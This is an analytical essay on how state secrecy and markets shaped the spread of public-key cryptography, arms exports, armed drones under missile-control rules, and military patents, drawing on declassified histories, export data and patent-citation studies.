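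GCHQ at first released only retyped copies of its papers, and Campbell reports that historians of mathematics found this unsatisfactory because someone could have improved the text while retyping it. GCHQ later released scans of Ellis's and Cocks's papers, and a comparison on Cryptography Stack Exchange found that they differ from the retyped versions only in small details. There is also American evidence in *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's short history for the history center of the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. It describes an October 1976 memo in which Andrew Arenth of the NSA credited Williamson's 1974 paper and concluded that the secret was out.

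### What each side could gain

GCHQ served one government, which would not have rewarded it for publishing. Publishing might also have helped foreign governments protect messages that GCHQ wanted to read. Ellis wrote that most scientists try to publish first because their work gains value by spreading, but that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible about it.

The idea would have made keys cheaper to distribute, but the equipment of the time was slow. Williamson guessed that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key, although he thought special hardware could make the method practical. In December 1977, nearly eight years after his proof, Ellis wrote that GCHQ was considering applications.

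In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier goes further and argues that the British did not see the idea as a solution to key management, and never thought of digital signatures, because military users have different problems from businesses. The first claim is doubtful. Ellis's account starts with the armed forces' problem of managing keys. He wrote it after the Americans had made that use famous, but Cocks had already proposed doing without shared key lists in his 1973 note. The claim about signatures is more convincing, since none of the released papers contains the idea.

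The secrecy also kept the idea from people on GCHQ's own side. Campbell reports that a leading American designer of systems for verifying arms treaties first read about public keys in *Scientific American* and started work immediately. By 1986, American monitoring equipment around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan used RSA.

By the mid-1980s GCHQ was looking for customers beyond the military and diplomats, and credit for inventing public-key cryptography would have improved its reputation with them. It planned an announcement for 1987. Then Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, published his memoir *Spycatcher*, which embarrassed the government, and GCHQ stayed silent for another ten years. Ellis died a month before Cocks announced the work in December 1997.

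The American inventors could gain reputation by publishing and money by patenting. Stanford and MIT applied for patents on the methods. The publisher O'Reilly calls those patents a major barrier, over the next two decades, to most individuals and companies that wanted to use the methods. The seller's ownership therefore slowed the spread of a published idea.

Government money had contributed to the open invention too. Rivest had a grant from the US National Science Foundation, and the NSA had reviewed the application. According to a declassified NSA history quoted in Stanford Magazine, its wording was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat."

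### Banks and the Data Encryption Standard

Banks wanted encryption because they were moving money electronically and putting cash machines on ordinary telephone lines. In the early 1970s the available products were incompatible, which discouraged buyers, according to an economic study for NIST, the US standards agency. The agency, then called the National Bureau of Standards, asked the public for a standard method in 1973. It received nothing suitable, so it asked again in 1974, and IBM submitted a design. IBM agreed to let anyone make and sell equipment using the design without paying royalties. The bureau adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in November 1976.

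The study estimated how much the economy gained because banks could replace paper transactions sooner. The net benefit was $345 million in 2000 dollars if industry would otherwise have agreed on a standard three years later, and $1.19 billion if it would have agreed six years later. These estimates are rough because the researchers could not get manufacturers to answer a survey and relied on published figures for banks' costs.

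The government therefore helped commercial encryption to spread, but the NSA also tried to limit its strength. Declassified documents described in Stanford Magazine record that the agency wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying them all takes 256 times as long with 56 bits as with 48, but only 1/256 as long as with 64. In 1979 the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, called the allegation that the agency had weakened DES "totally false."

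### The NSA's attempts at control

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers, and warned that publishing on cryptography might break arms export laws. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was legal, but that the university could not go to jail for him if a court disagreed. That October Hellman presented his students' research at a conference himself because the lawyer thought a professor would be easier to defend.

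Inman had become director that summer, and recalls thinking that the only early buyers of encryption besides governments were drug dealers. He went to California to ask academics and company leaders why they cared about encryption. They told him that commercial computers would soon need protection and that the government would not provide it.

Inman still wanted more control and sought a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, which had made nuclear information secret by default. The NSA's history calls the proposal "dead on arrival." Congress wanted to free American commerce from Pentagon restrictions, and President Jimmy Carter's administration was wary of interfering with academic freedom. Inman settled for a voluntary arrangement in which researchers sent papers to the NSA before publication. It lasted about a decade, until commercial uses of cryptography had multiplied.

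The NSA could also ask the patent office for a secrecy order, which stops an inventor from disclosing an invention. In 1978 it obtained two that drew wide publicity. One covered a cipher device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and the other a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three others. Inman called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print. He had approved the Nicolai order himself when his reviewers disagreed, on the principle that the agency should "err on the side of national security." The NSA later withdrew both orders.

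The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) records that the NSA then required a board of senior staff to approve such requests, and canceled 62 orders in one year. By 1980 it had only seven in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

Inman defended the Davida secrecy order by saying that secrecy would not have been an issue if Davida had published in a journal, but that applying for a patent meant Davida wanted to profit. This complicates the argument about markets, because under those rules the government could silence an inventor who hoped to sell an idea more easily than one who gave it away.

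The NSA also tried to use research grants. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his research, because the NSA wanted to pay for them. Adleman feared that the NSA would classify the results and refused to take its money. The foundation eventually gave him his grant.

### The fight over exports

By then the government had lost control of the research, but it could still restrict the products. The United States treated encryption as a munition, so every export needed a license naming the final customer. Approval could take months, and companies that sold through dealers often did not know who the final customer was.

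These rules also limited encryption within the United States. Diffie and Landau note that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to pay for a second, stronger version for Americans. The companies' need for foreign customers, which should have helped the technology spread, gave the government influence over what they sold to everyone.

In 1992 the government agreed with RSA Data Security, the company that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had founded, to approve encryption exports quickly if the keys had no more than 40 bits. A personal computer could break such a key in about a month. A 56-bit key would have taken the same computer 65,536 times as long, or about 5,500 years.

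The government then proposed a stronger cipher, Clipper, with an 80-bit key and a built-in way for officials to read the messages, but hardly anyone wanted it. The programmer Philip Zimmermann had written Pretty Good Privacy, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case. MIT Press had printed the program's full code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge the publication.

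Several groups pressed for change in the following years. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the report of a panel convened at Congress's request, recommended looser controls. Thirteen of the panel's 16 experts had security clearances. Members of Congress introduced bills to free encryption exports. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued in court that the First Amendment protected his right to publish code online. He won twice, although the appeals court later withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place. Computer companies also lobbied, including Sun Microsystems, where Diffie and Landau worked. Their history is written from one side of the dispute, since they say they spent seven years trying to remove the restrictions to help Sun's development and marketing.

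The government relaxed its export controls in stages. In 1996 it moved most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which handles goods with civilian uses. It also offered companies two years of easier exports for DES products if they promised to develop systems that would let officials recover the keys. In September 1998 it dropped that condition for keys of up to 56 bits, but by then customers expected 128-bit keys.

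A year later, a bill to relax the rules had passed five committees and was on its way to the full House of Representatives. On September 16, 1999, Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley, announced that the administration would change the rules itself. Under new regulations on January 14, 2000, companies could export mass-market products with keys of any length after a single review, but sales to foreign governments remained restricted. In June the European Union ended export controls on encryption among its members and close partners, and in July the United States dropped its license requirement for the same countries.

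Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the change. Internet commerce needed encryption, and volunteers around the world were writing free software that no single company controlled. The Pentagon wanted to buy cheap commercial software with good security, but companies would not build it while they could not export it. Europeans no longer wanted to follow American policy after learning that Echelon, an American-led surveillance network, was intercepting commercial communications. The timing suggests that the administration gave way when it did because of Congress and the election. By changing the regulations before Congress could change the law, it also kept the power to tighten them again.

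### Profit or scientific custom?

The two groups of inventors differed in more than their customers. Diffie and Hellman were academics whose careers depended on publishing, and they had no product to sell in 1976. Hellman told Stanford's lawyer that commerce needed encryption, but he has since admitted that ego also drove him during the dispute with the NSA, when he told himself he had "a tiger by the tail." Diffie says he was always concerned about individual privacy. Their decision to publish is therefore better evidence for the effect of scientific custom than of profit.

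Later conduct supports this reading. The MIT researchers had given their method away by post as academics, but their company, RSA Data Security, kept some of the methods in its products as trade secrets, including the two ciphers approved under the 1992 export deal.

Commerce played a larger part in the spread of products, which took much longer. Inman recalls that for years there was supply but no demand outside governments, so the agency lost less foreign intelligence than he had feared. Diffie and Landau say export controls held back encryption for forty years, but they concede that American customers did not want strong security enough to pay for a separate domestic version. Weak demand must account for some of the delay, though nobody has measured how much.

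GCHQ's limited interest in public-key cryptography explains why the agency was slow to use it, but not why it kept the idea secret. Soviet officials had no use for Ufimtsev's radar theory either, but he could publish unless an official stopped him, while Ellis had to stay silent until an official released his work. When Ellis met Diffie in 1982, he would not discuss the invention, but he told Diffie, according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, "you did more with it than we did."

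## Armed drones and export-dependent arms makers

Unlike GCHQ, which lost no sales by keeping its invention secret, arms makers have products to sell abroad. Nearly every tank, frigate and fighter has only one domestic buyer, yet the United States exported major arms to 99 states between 2021 and 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's fact sheet *Trends in international arms transfers, 2025* (2026). Its share of world arms exports was larger than those of the next seven suppliers combined. This suggests that having a single domestic buyer is not enough to keep weapons at home, since the country with the richest such buyer is also the largest exporter.

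### Why governments want exports

The monopsony argument focuses on the contractor, which has usually recovered its development costs before it sells anything abroad. The government paid those costs, and exports are its best chance of getting some of the money back.

Dunne, García-Alonso and colleagues, in *Military Procurement, Industry Structure and Regional Conflict*, divide the cost of a weapon into setting up production, research (which costs more the better the weapon has to be) and building each unit. Only the last grows with the number built, so

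average cost = (set-up + research) ÷ number built + cost of building one

Suppose a hypothetical fighter costs $6 billion to develop and prepare for production, and each aircraft then costs $50 million to build. A government that buys 100 pays $110 million for each. If foreign air forces buy another 100 and everyone pays the same price, it falls to $80 million, and the home government saves $3 billion, or 27 percent of its bill. A richer government that buys 1,000 pays $56 million each, and 100 exports reduce that only to about $55.5 million. Even if foreign buyers paid its contractor $80 million per aircraft, the $3 billion above the cost of building those aircraft would cover only about 5 percent of the richer government's bill.

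Exports also keep factories open between home orders. Salmon (2025), in *Rapport d'information sur le soutien public à l'industrie de défense*, a report to the French National Assembly, calls them vital to firms when national orders are low, and proposes contracts whose price depends on how well the firm sells abroad. According to Vie publique's *Rapport au Parlement sur les exportations d'armement de la France* (2026), the government's annual report on arms exports, French planners considered export needs early in developing the latest versions of the Rafale fighter. The United States, by contrast, developed the F-22 without planning for exports. A single home buyer can therefore write a specification with foreign customers in mind if it wants export revenue.

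An exporting state may also want the loyalty of the countries that buy its arms. The French report treats arms exports as inseparable from defense policy because they help build partnerships and alliances.

Public funding can make a contractor more willing to license its technology abroad, contrary to the monopsony argument. Issues in Science and Technology's *An Economic Strategy to Control Arms Proliferation*, written in the late 1990s, gives the example of a company that licenses technology to Japan for $800 million after American taxpayers have spent $4 billion on it. Because the company did not spend the $4 billion itself, it does not need to recover that money and only has to judge whether $800 million is worth more than the sales it may later lose to Japanese competitors. The US government allowed such transfers during the Cold War because it wanted stronger allies.

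### How much of their output countries export

The available figures come from different years and methods, so small differences between them mean little:

| Country | Exports as a share of arms sales | Year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 25% (rough estimate) | 2014–2016 |
| France | 23% | 2012 |
| France | About 33% | 2025 |
| Sweden | 54% | 2012 |
| Israel | 59% | 1989 |

The 2012 figures are from Beraud-Sudreau (2015), *The extra-EU defence exports' effects on European armaments cooperation*, and here include sales to other European Union members. Beraud-Sudreau measures dependence only by sales outside the Union. Beraud-Sudreau suggests that these exports matter to a country's arms industry once they reach about 20 percent of its sales, and that at 50 percent, losing large foreign markets could threaten the industry's survival. Exports outside the Union made up 20 percent of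 sales for France and 38 percent for Sweden. Sweden's military cuts after the Cold War left it with a very large arms industry for a country its size.

The later French figure is Salmon's average for firms' military business, so it does not prove that the share has risen. Some firms depend much more on exports. Dassault Aviation, which makes the Rafale, earned 64 percent of its defense revenue abroad in 2025 (€2,973 million of €4,645 million), according to results published by the military website Theatrum Belli. Dassault delivered 26 Rafales that year, 15 of them to foreign customers.

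The American estimate uses two figures from Jonathan Caverley, a political scientist at the US Naval War College. In the Carnegie Council interview *Slowing the Proliferation of Major Conventional Weapons with Jonathan D. Caverley* (2017), he put American spending on weapons in 2014 at about $100 billion. The notes to his article *Slowing the Proliferation of Major Conventional Weapons* (2017) give government arms sales of $33.6 billion for fiscal 2016. That makes exports about a quarter of the total (33.6 ÷ 133.6), although the sales figure includes services and leaves out deals that firms make directly. The share may be higher now, since the French report puts the same kind of sales at $104 billion in fiscal 2025.

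By share alone, the United States looks fairly similar to France, but its domestic orders are much larger. Its 2014 spending on weapons was about 15 percent larger than Russia's entire military budget, so most American production lines could stay open without foreign customers.

Israel's arms industry came to depend on exports while it still had only one buyer at home. Lifshitz, in *The Strategic Importance of the Defense Industries in Israel*, recalls that exports began as a way to even out the army's orders and lower its costs. After 1983, the government cut defense spending within Israel from about $3.2 billion a year to $2.6 billion. Defense Minister Yitzhak Rabin told the industry that only firms that exported would survive, according to *Israel's Defense Industry*, a study from around 1990. Between 1985 and 1989, exports' share of the industry's sales rose from 47 to 59 percent while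 total sales fell by 5 percent. Domestic sales therefore fell by about a quarter, and exports grew by about a fifth.

Lifshitz, writing around 2020, reports that most of the industry's activity no longer involves supplying Israel's own forces, though no later percentage is directly comparable. Israel's Ministry of Defense announced $19.2 billion of export contracts for 2025 in *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026). The ministry had eased its licensing rules, and its director general said the budget for building up Israel's forces relied heavily on such deals.

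The monopsony argument therefore needs amending. A rich home buyer can refuse exports, while a small one may have to approve them to keep its arms industry alive. Caverley argues that countries with a gentler reputation than the United States, such as Sweden, tend to have fairly lax export rules because their arms makers need the sales. But a government that can refuse exports may still approve them, as the American sales figures show.

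### Can a dominant seller slow the market?

Caverley argues that American dominance of the arms market slows the spread of major weapons, even if American motives are no better than anyone else's. Competition lowers prices and raises quality, which benefits customers but also helps dangerous weapons spread. A dominant seller can restrict supply and charge more. Caverley argues that the United States takes much of the resulting gain as political influence instead of money. It can refuse to transfer the underlying technology, inspect how customers use their weapons and forbid them to pass the weapons on.

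The United States had about a third of the world arms market in 2017, Russia had 20 to 23 percent, and China, Germany, France and Britain had around 5 percent each. Caverley suggests an informal cartel in which the United States would buy more from friendly suppliers and let them have some of the business, in return for restraint. The United States hardly needs their help at the top of the market, where the F-35 had never lost an international competition at the time, despite its price.

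It is less clear whether Washington uses this position to deny weapons to repressive governments, and the statistical studies cited in Caverley's article disagree. Shannon Blanton found that American exports were linked to customers' records on human rights and democracy, while Jennifer Erickson found little connection with human rights. Erickson also found that the leading European exporters transferred more arms to countries with worse human rights records, which fits the idea that smaller home markets make sellers less selective.

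Caverley thinks only a few customers are large enough to sustain a rival to the American arms industry. India alone took around 40 percent of Russia's arms exports, so Washington has reason to compete there, but it can refuse a small customer such as Thailand without doing much for Russian industry. Caverley concedes that American restraint has sent business to other sellers, which is the usual objection to it. Over about five years, American arms agreements with the Middle East fell by 37 percent, while those of France, Germany, Italy and Britain tripled and Russia's quadrupled.

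This answer works for a weapon that few countries can make, but it is weaker if a new supplier can enter the market cheaply and sell to dozens of small customers.

### The missile rules and the Reaper

Armed drones are a test of both views because the United States restricted exports of them for years while other countries learned to build their own. The large, reusable kind circles for hours at medium altitude, fires guided weapons and returns to base. The best-known examples are the American MQ-9 Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. The United States carried out its first armed drone strike in November 2001 with an earlier model, the Predator.

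The main restriction on drone exports came from the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States and six other countries set up in 1987 to slow the spread of systems that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It now has 35 partners, who apply its guidelines voluntarily through their own laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), partners should have "a strong presumption to deny" exports of any unmanned system that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. They may make rare exceptions for these "Category I" systems, but may not export the factories that make them. Governments have more freedom to export smaller systems, which fall into Category II.

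The regime does not cover manned aircraft, so American officials could approve the sale of an F-16 fighter but were supposed to presume against selling a Reaper, which is slower and carries fewer weapons.

The Missile Technology Control Regime restricted the other main suppliers less. China is not a partner in the regime, though it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. Turkey is a partner, but its TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, far below the Category I threshold. Turkey has also exported the Akinci, a larger drone that exceeds the threshold.

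### Who supplied the drones

Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a list kept by a British campaign group, covered 54 countries in November 2026. ("MALE" stands for medium-altitude, long-endurance.) Sorting its entries by where each country got its first armed drones gives these totals:

| First supplier | Up to 2017 | 2018–2020 | 2021–November 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
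| Turkey | 0 | 3 | 24 | 27 |
| China | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Six of the remaining 11 countries make their own drones, Germany got its drones from Israel, and Algeria, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Sudan had mixed or uncertain sources. All six countries that bought American drones are European allies.

Counting sales instead of countries gives a similar ranking. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, records 69 sales of armed drones by the three countries between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent. The dataset's totals since 1995, as reported by the news agency JNS, are 47 armed drone transfers by Turkey, 34 by China, 12 by the United States and 8 by Iran.

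Israel was an early supplier, and Caverley's article describes it as the world's dominant drone exporter, "largely thanks to U.S. restraint." Many of the drones it exported were unarmed, so Israel barely appears in the table. By 2025, drones made up only 4 percent of its export contracts.

Chinese drones reached Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2015, and Egypt and Jordan in 2016. Some buyers were disappointed, as only one of Iraq's drones was reportedly working by 2019, and Jordan put its six up for sale. Chinese exports then declined as Turkey took over the market, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025).

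Turkey's success poses a problem for the original monopsony argument. Baykar, a private company owned by the family of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's son-in-law, delivered its first TB2 drones to the Turkish army in March 2016. Ukraine received its first TB2s three years later, and less than eight years after that, Turkey had supplied 26 more countries. The TB2 was a purely military product with one domestic customer, but the Turkish government was eager to export it. According to the trade publication DroneXL (2026), Algeria objected when Turkey agreed to supply neighboring Morocco, and Turkey responded by selling to Algeria as well.

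DroneXL attributes Turkey's business in the Arab world to Washington's refusal to sell for most of a decade, and CNAS also blames American adherence to the Missile Technology Control Regime. The UAE's purchases fit that account well. It bought Chinese drones. The United States approved a sale of Reapers to it in 2020, but President Joe Biden's administration paused the sale. By September 2022, Turkey had delivered 20 TB2s to the UAE.

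But Turkey had other advantages. Crisis Group, which researches armed conflicts, puts the price of a TB2 at about $5 million and that of a Reaper at an estimated $20 million. Turkey also delivered quickly, and the TB2 had done well in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Togo and Niger might not have bought Reapers even if American export rules had allowed it. American restraint probably explains the Gulf sales much better than those in West Africa.

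The restraint may also have delayed the spread of armed drones. About 14 years passed between the first American drone strike and the first wave of Chinese exports, though other countries needed part of that time to learn how to build the aircraft. Once they had, Washington could no longer decide who got armed drones. Caverley's argument holds better for the F-35, which has no close substitute from another seller, than for drones, where many buyers found a $5 million aircraft good enough.

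### The rule changes of 2020 and 2025

Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, reports that American manufacturers lobbied for years to sell large drones to more foreign customers. A contractor whose export license applications are often denied can also try to change the policy, and the prospect of many sales makes that effort worthwhile.

On July 24, 2020, the Trump administration announced it would treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 kilometers per hour. This removed the presumption of denial for aircraft like the Reaper while keeping it for cruise missiles. The Biden administration retained the policy.

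CNAS notes that the United States still rarely exported armed drones after it adopted a looser reading of the missile regime. According to Small Wars Journal, African governments acquired 1,959 drones, including 247 American ones, but only 29 of the American drones arrived after 2020. The looser reading did not oblige officials to approve any particular sale, as the UAE discovered, and it did not lower the Reaper's price.

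On January 7, 2025, the Biden administration issued further guidance that allowed more flexible case-by-case review, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* (Wilson and Swope, 2025). On September 15, the second Trump administration went further and began reviewing drone exports much as it reviews fighter exports. Reuters (2025) expected this to help the UAE and countries in Eastern Europe that had struggled to obtain American drones. It could also allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers, according to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025). An American official said the aim was to become the leading supplier instead of "ceding that space to Turkey and China."

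American restraint had encouraged competition, which then became a reason to end that restraint. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that even the 2025 change was modest and that the United States should share more capable drones and missiles with selected partners.

Results will take time because large drones take years to deliver. In November 2026, Drone Wars UK still listed no American armed drones in Saudi Arabia or the UAE. The orders it recorded came largely from allies, including eight aircraft for Germany from 2028 and four for Denmark in 2028 and 2029. Saudi Arabia had contracts with Baykar to buy the Akinci and produce it at home, and even if the Reapers arrive, they will not reverse that transfer of know-how.

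### Small drones from commercial parts

Ukraine used its TB2s heavily against advancing Russian forces in early 2022, but sightings became rare after that summer. American senators urged Washington to send Reapers, but American officials and Ukrainian pilots said Russian air defenses would shoot the Reapers down.

Both armies came to rely on much smaller aircraft called first-person-view (FPV) drones. A pilot steers the drone using video from its onboard camera and usually crashes it, with an explosive attached, into the target. The design comes from hobby racing. It uses the kinds of motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers that companies, many of them Chinese, make for hobbyists and photographers. Volunteers around the world have written free software to fly it. A basic model costs a few hundred dollars.

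A fighter's development cost is spread over a few hundred aircraft, while the cost of developing the small motors and cameras used in drones is spread over millions of civilian sales before any army buys one, so an army pays little more than the cost of making the parts. It also doesn't need a foreign government to sell it a weapon, because a small workshop can assemble a drone from parts bought online.

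The missile regime was never meant to stop such aircraft, which carry a few kilograms over a few tens of kilometers. Lifshitz had already observed that arms makers were adopting civilian technologies that no government could keep from foreigners. But governments can still interfere with the supply of parts. In September 2023 China began requiring export licenses for certain drones and components, and Ukrainian manufacturers had to rely more on intermediaries and make more parts themselves.

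Civilian industry also supplied a way to avoid radio jamming. Some FPV drones now trail a thin optical fiber, the same kind used for internet traffic, that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio link to jam.

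## Patent evidence on secrecy and military inventions

Historians mostly write about technologies that became famous, so stealth aircraft, submarines, centrifuges, ciphers and drones are not a representative sample. Patent records also cover thousands of obscure inventions. Schmid compared military patents with civilian ones from the same organizations and found that later patents cited both about equally often. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) found that US government orders to keep inventions secret during the Second World War held back later work, at least where the inventor had no government research contract.

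### Citations as a measure

A patent applicant has to show that an invention is new, so a published patent lists earlier patents on similar inventions. Economists count how many later patents cite a given one and treat a high count as a sign that the technology has spread. For example, Schmid describes two patents from 2010, one filed by Raytheon and one by the US Navy. Later patents cited Raytheon's once and the Navy's three times.

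A citation does not prove that one inventor learned from another. Gross notes that patent examiners, not inventors, seem to have added most citations in American patents until the early 1990s, and therefore treats a citation as evidence only that two inventions are closely related. Legal scholars point out that inventors and their lawyers have reasons to avoid reading other people's patents and to reveal as little as possible in their own.

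Military technology can spread in many ways that produce no patent citations. Japan's purchase of the F-35 did not require any inventor to cite a patent, and neither did A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs. Patents also leave out know-how that workers never write down, and inventors cannot cite patents whose publication the government has blocked.

### Military and civilian patents compared

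Schmid started with the 50 organizations that held the most military patents and dropped those whose patents were less than 5 percent military, such as Samsung and IBM. The remaining 35 included Boeing, Raytheon, Thales, Saab and the three US military departments. They filed 17,735 patents between 2006 and 2010, with an invention patented in several countries counted only once. Of these, 2,112 were military according to categories that specialists at the data company Thomson Reuters assign by hand, rather than the standard international categories, which would have counted an electronic dart game by Sega as a weapon.

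Using the same organizations for both groups keeps differences between, say, missile makers and toy makers from affecting the result. But if defense work makes a whole company secretive, its civilian patents will also spread slowly, and this comparison will not show the effect.

Schmid took four predictions from earlier research:

- Military patents spread less than comparable civilian ones, because the defense sector is a closed system.
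- Military patents spread more when a firm holds them than when a government agency does.
- They spread more when their owner has more experience of patenting, because experienced organizations tend to develop less specialized technology.
- They spread more where patent rights are strong, because firms then have more reason to commercialize their inventions.

The average patent in the sample had 2.3 citations, but 43 percent had none and one had 200. Schmid therefore used negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts that vary this widely:

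log(expected citations) = constant + b × military + controls

"Military" is 1 for a military patent and 0 for a civilian one, so b measures the difference between them. The controls are the number of technical categories the patent covers, the number of earlier patents it cites, the number of jurisdictions where the owner filed it, and the year. For the other three predictions, Schmid used only the military patents and replaced "military" with the factor being tested.

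The results are below, with t-statistics in brackets. A t-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

| Factor | All patents | Without US patents |
|---|---|---|
| Military rather than civilian | −0.0315 (−0.70) | −0.109 (−1.68) |
| Government agency as sole owner | −0.0549 (−0.52) | −0.0969 (−0.57) |
| Owner's experience, per patent filed | 0.000129 (3.58) | 0.000193 (3.34) |
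| Strength of patent rights, per point on a five-point index | 1.087 (6.85) | −0.231 (−1.21) |

Military patents received about 3 percent fewer citations than civilian ones (e^(−0.0315) ≈ 0.97). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 11 percent fewer to 6 percent more, so a large gap among published patents is unlikely. Without the American patents, military patents received about 10 percent fewer citations, with an interval from 21 percent fewer to 2 percent more. That difference is not statistically significant, but the true gap could still be sizable.

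The comparison between governments and firms is less precise because government agencies were the sole owners of only 421 military patents. These patents received about 5 percent fewer citations than the rest, with an interval from 23 percent fewer to 16 percent more. The comparison is also based on who owned each patent, not who paid for the work.

Patents from more experienced owners were cited more, by about 14 percent for every 1,000 patents the owner had filed, but the relationship was reversed among American patents alone. The result for patent rights probably also reflects the United States, which has the highest score on the index and unusually well-cited patents.

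Schmid repeated the analysis without the most heavily cited patents, and again with a model that treats uncited patents separately. Neither change produced a gap between military and civilian patents. About 0.4 percent of the patents in each group had 30 or more citations (8 of the 2,112 military patents and 62 of the other 15,623).

### Schmid's explanation

Schmid accepts that classification and export controls obstruct the flow of knowledge, but suggests that military funding may make up for this by going disproportionately to general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use. The idea comes from the economist Vernon Ruttan, who traced the contribution of military funding to aircraft, computers, the internet, nuclear power, semiconductors and satellite communications. Ruttan argued that private firms invest too little in such technologies because no single firm can capture most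 of the gains and because the work can take decades. He estimated that without military funding, the first web browser would have appeared in 2002 instead of 1990.

Schmid did not test this explanation, and it does not fit the study well. The regressions control for the number of technical categories a patent covers, which should remove part of any advantage that broad technologies have. The military patents in the sample also include a system for refueling one drone from another and a double-barreled firearm, neither of which is a general-purpose technology. Schmid also raises a simpler possibility, that the military and civilian systems are no longer as separate as they were when Branscomb and colleagues described them in 1992.

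### The secrecy orders of World War II

On July 1, 1940, Congress authorized the patent office to withhold a patent for as long as necessary and to order the applicant to keep the invention secret. From 1941, an inventor who disobeyed could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Examiners sent sensitive applications to a special office, where reviewers from four agencies considered them. One reviewer's recommendation was enough for a secrecy order, and the inventor could not appeal.

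By June 1945 the patent office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, or about one for every 25 applications. Gross calculated that, among applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, 45 percent in cryptography, 38 percent in radar and 29 percent in synthetic resins and rubber had received secrecy orders.

Many of these inventions had civilian uses, and their owners had commercial reasons to dislike the orders. National Cash Register, for example, risked losing patent rights in Britain because the American order barred it from pursuing the application it needed to keep them.

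Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so Gross could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. But the length of secrecy varied, because nearly all the remaining secrecy orders ended on November 30, 1945. Fewer than 800 stayed in force, mostly on nuclear energy. An invention from 1940 could have been secret for about five years, while one from 1945 was secret for only a few months.

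This allowed Gross to compare long periods of secrecy with short ones. Excluding the Manhattan Project, Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, 6,353 of which had become patents by 1979. Gross also used about 13,000 patents that officials had reviewed but decided not to make secret. If secrecy holds back later inventions, secret patents filed early in the war should do worse than those filed late, relative to other patents from the same field and year.

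They did, among patent owners who had no contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the government's main wartime research agency. A secret patent from 1940 was 6.5 percentage points less likely to receive any citation than one that officials had reviewed and left alone. A secret patent from 1945 was 6.4 points more likely. The effect of the longer secrecy was therefore

−6.5 − 6.4 = −12.9 percentage points

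in a group where 86 percent of patents received at least one citation.

Gross found no such effect among the agency's contractors, or in the sample as a whole. Because the effect appears in only part of the sample, it deserves some caution, but other checks support it. The same pattern did not appear in patents that officials reviewed but did not make secret, or in firms' citations of their own earlier patents. Secrecy should not have affected those citations, since firms knew about their own inventions.

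The results were similar for new technical vocabulary. Gross took 561 words that first appeared in the titles of non-contractors' patents between 1940 and 1944, and counted how many later patents had them in their titles. Words from secret patents filed in 1940 appeared in fewer later titles than other new words, but those from secret patents filed in 1943 and 1944 did not.

The loss seems to have been temporary. Long secrecy reduced citations mainly from patents filed three or four years after the original, and the difference then faded. Gross interprets this as a lost generation of follow-on inventions rather than the permanent loss of whole lines of research.

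The contractors may have escaped the effect because they could ask permission to share secret inventions with people the government considered reliable, especially military suppliers. Firms that worked for the government could therefore gain access to knowledge it withheld from others.

### Firms and their products

Secrecy orders also made firms less likely to patent in the same fields later. Gross examined how each owner's patenting in a field changed from before the war to after it, depending on the share of its wartime applications in that field that the government had made secret. Having all of these applications made secret, rather than almost none, reduced the chance that the owner patented in that field in 1946–1950 by 27 percentage points. The reduction was still about 25 points in 1956–1960. Among small patent owners, the reduction in 1946–1950 was 67 points, while there was no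 clear effect among the research agency's contractors.

Some firms may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross thinks many cut or redirected their research, because a switch to trade secrets should have been most common among large firms.

Evidence on products comes from Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer and the chemical company with the most secrecy orders. Gross searched five editions of its product catalog, from 1938 to 1955–56, for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles during the war. A typical edition contained about 10 percent of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed. The 1944 and 1946 editions contained almost none of the terms from secret patents, but in the other editions the two groups did not differ significantly.

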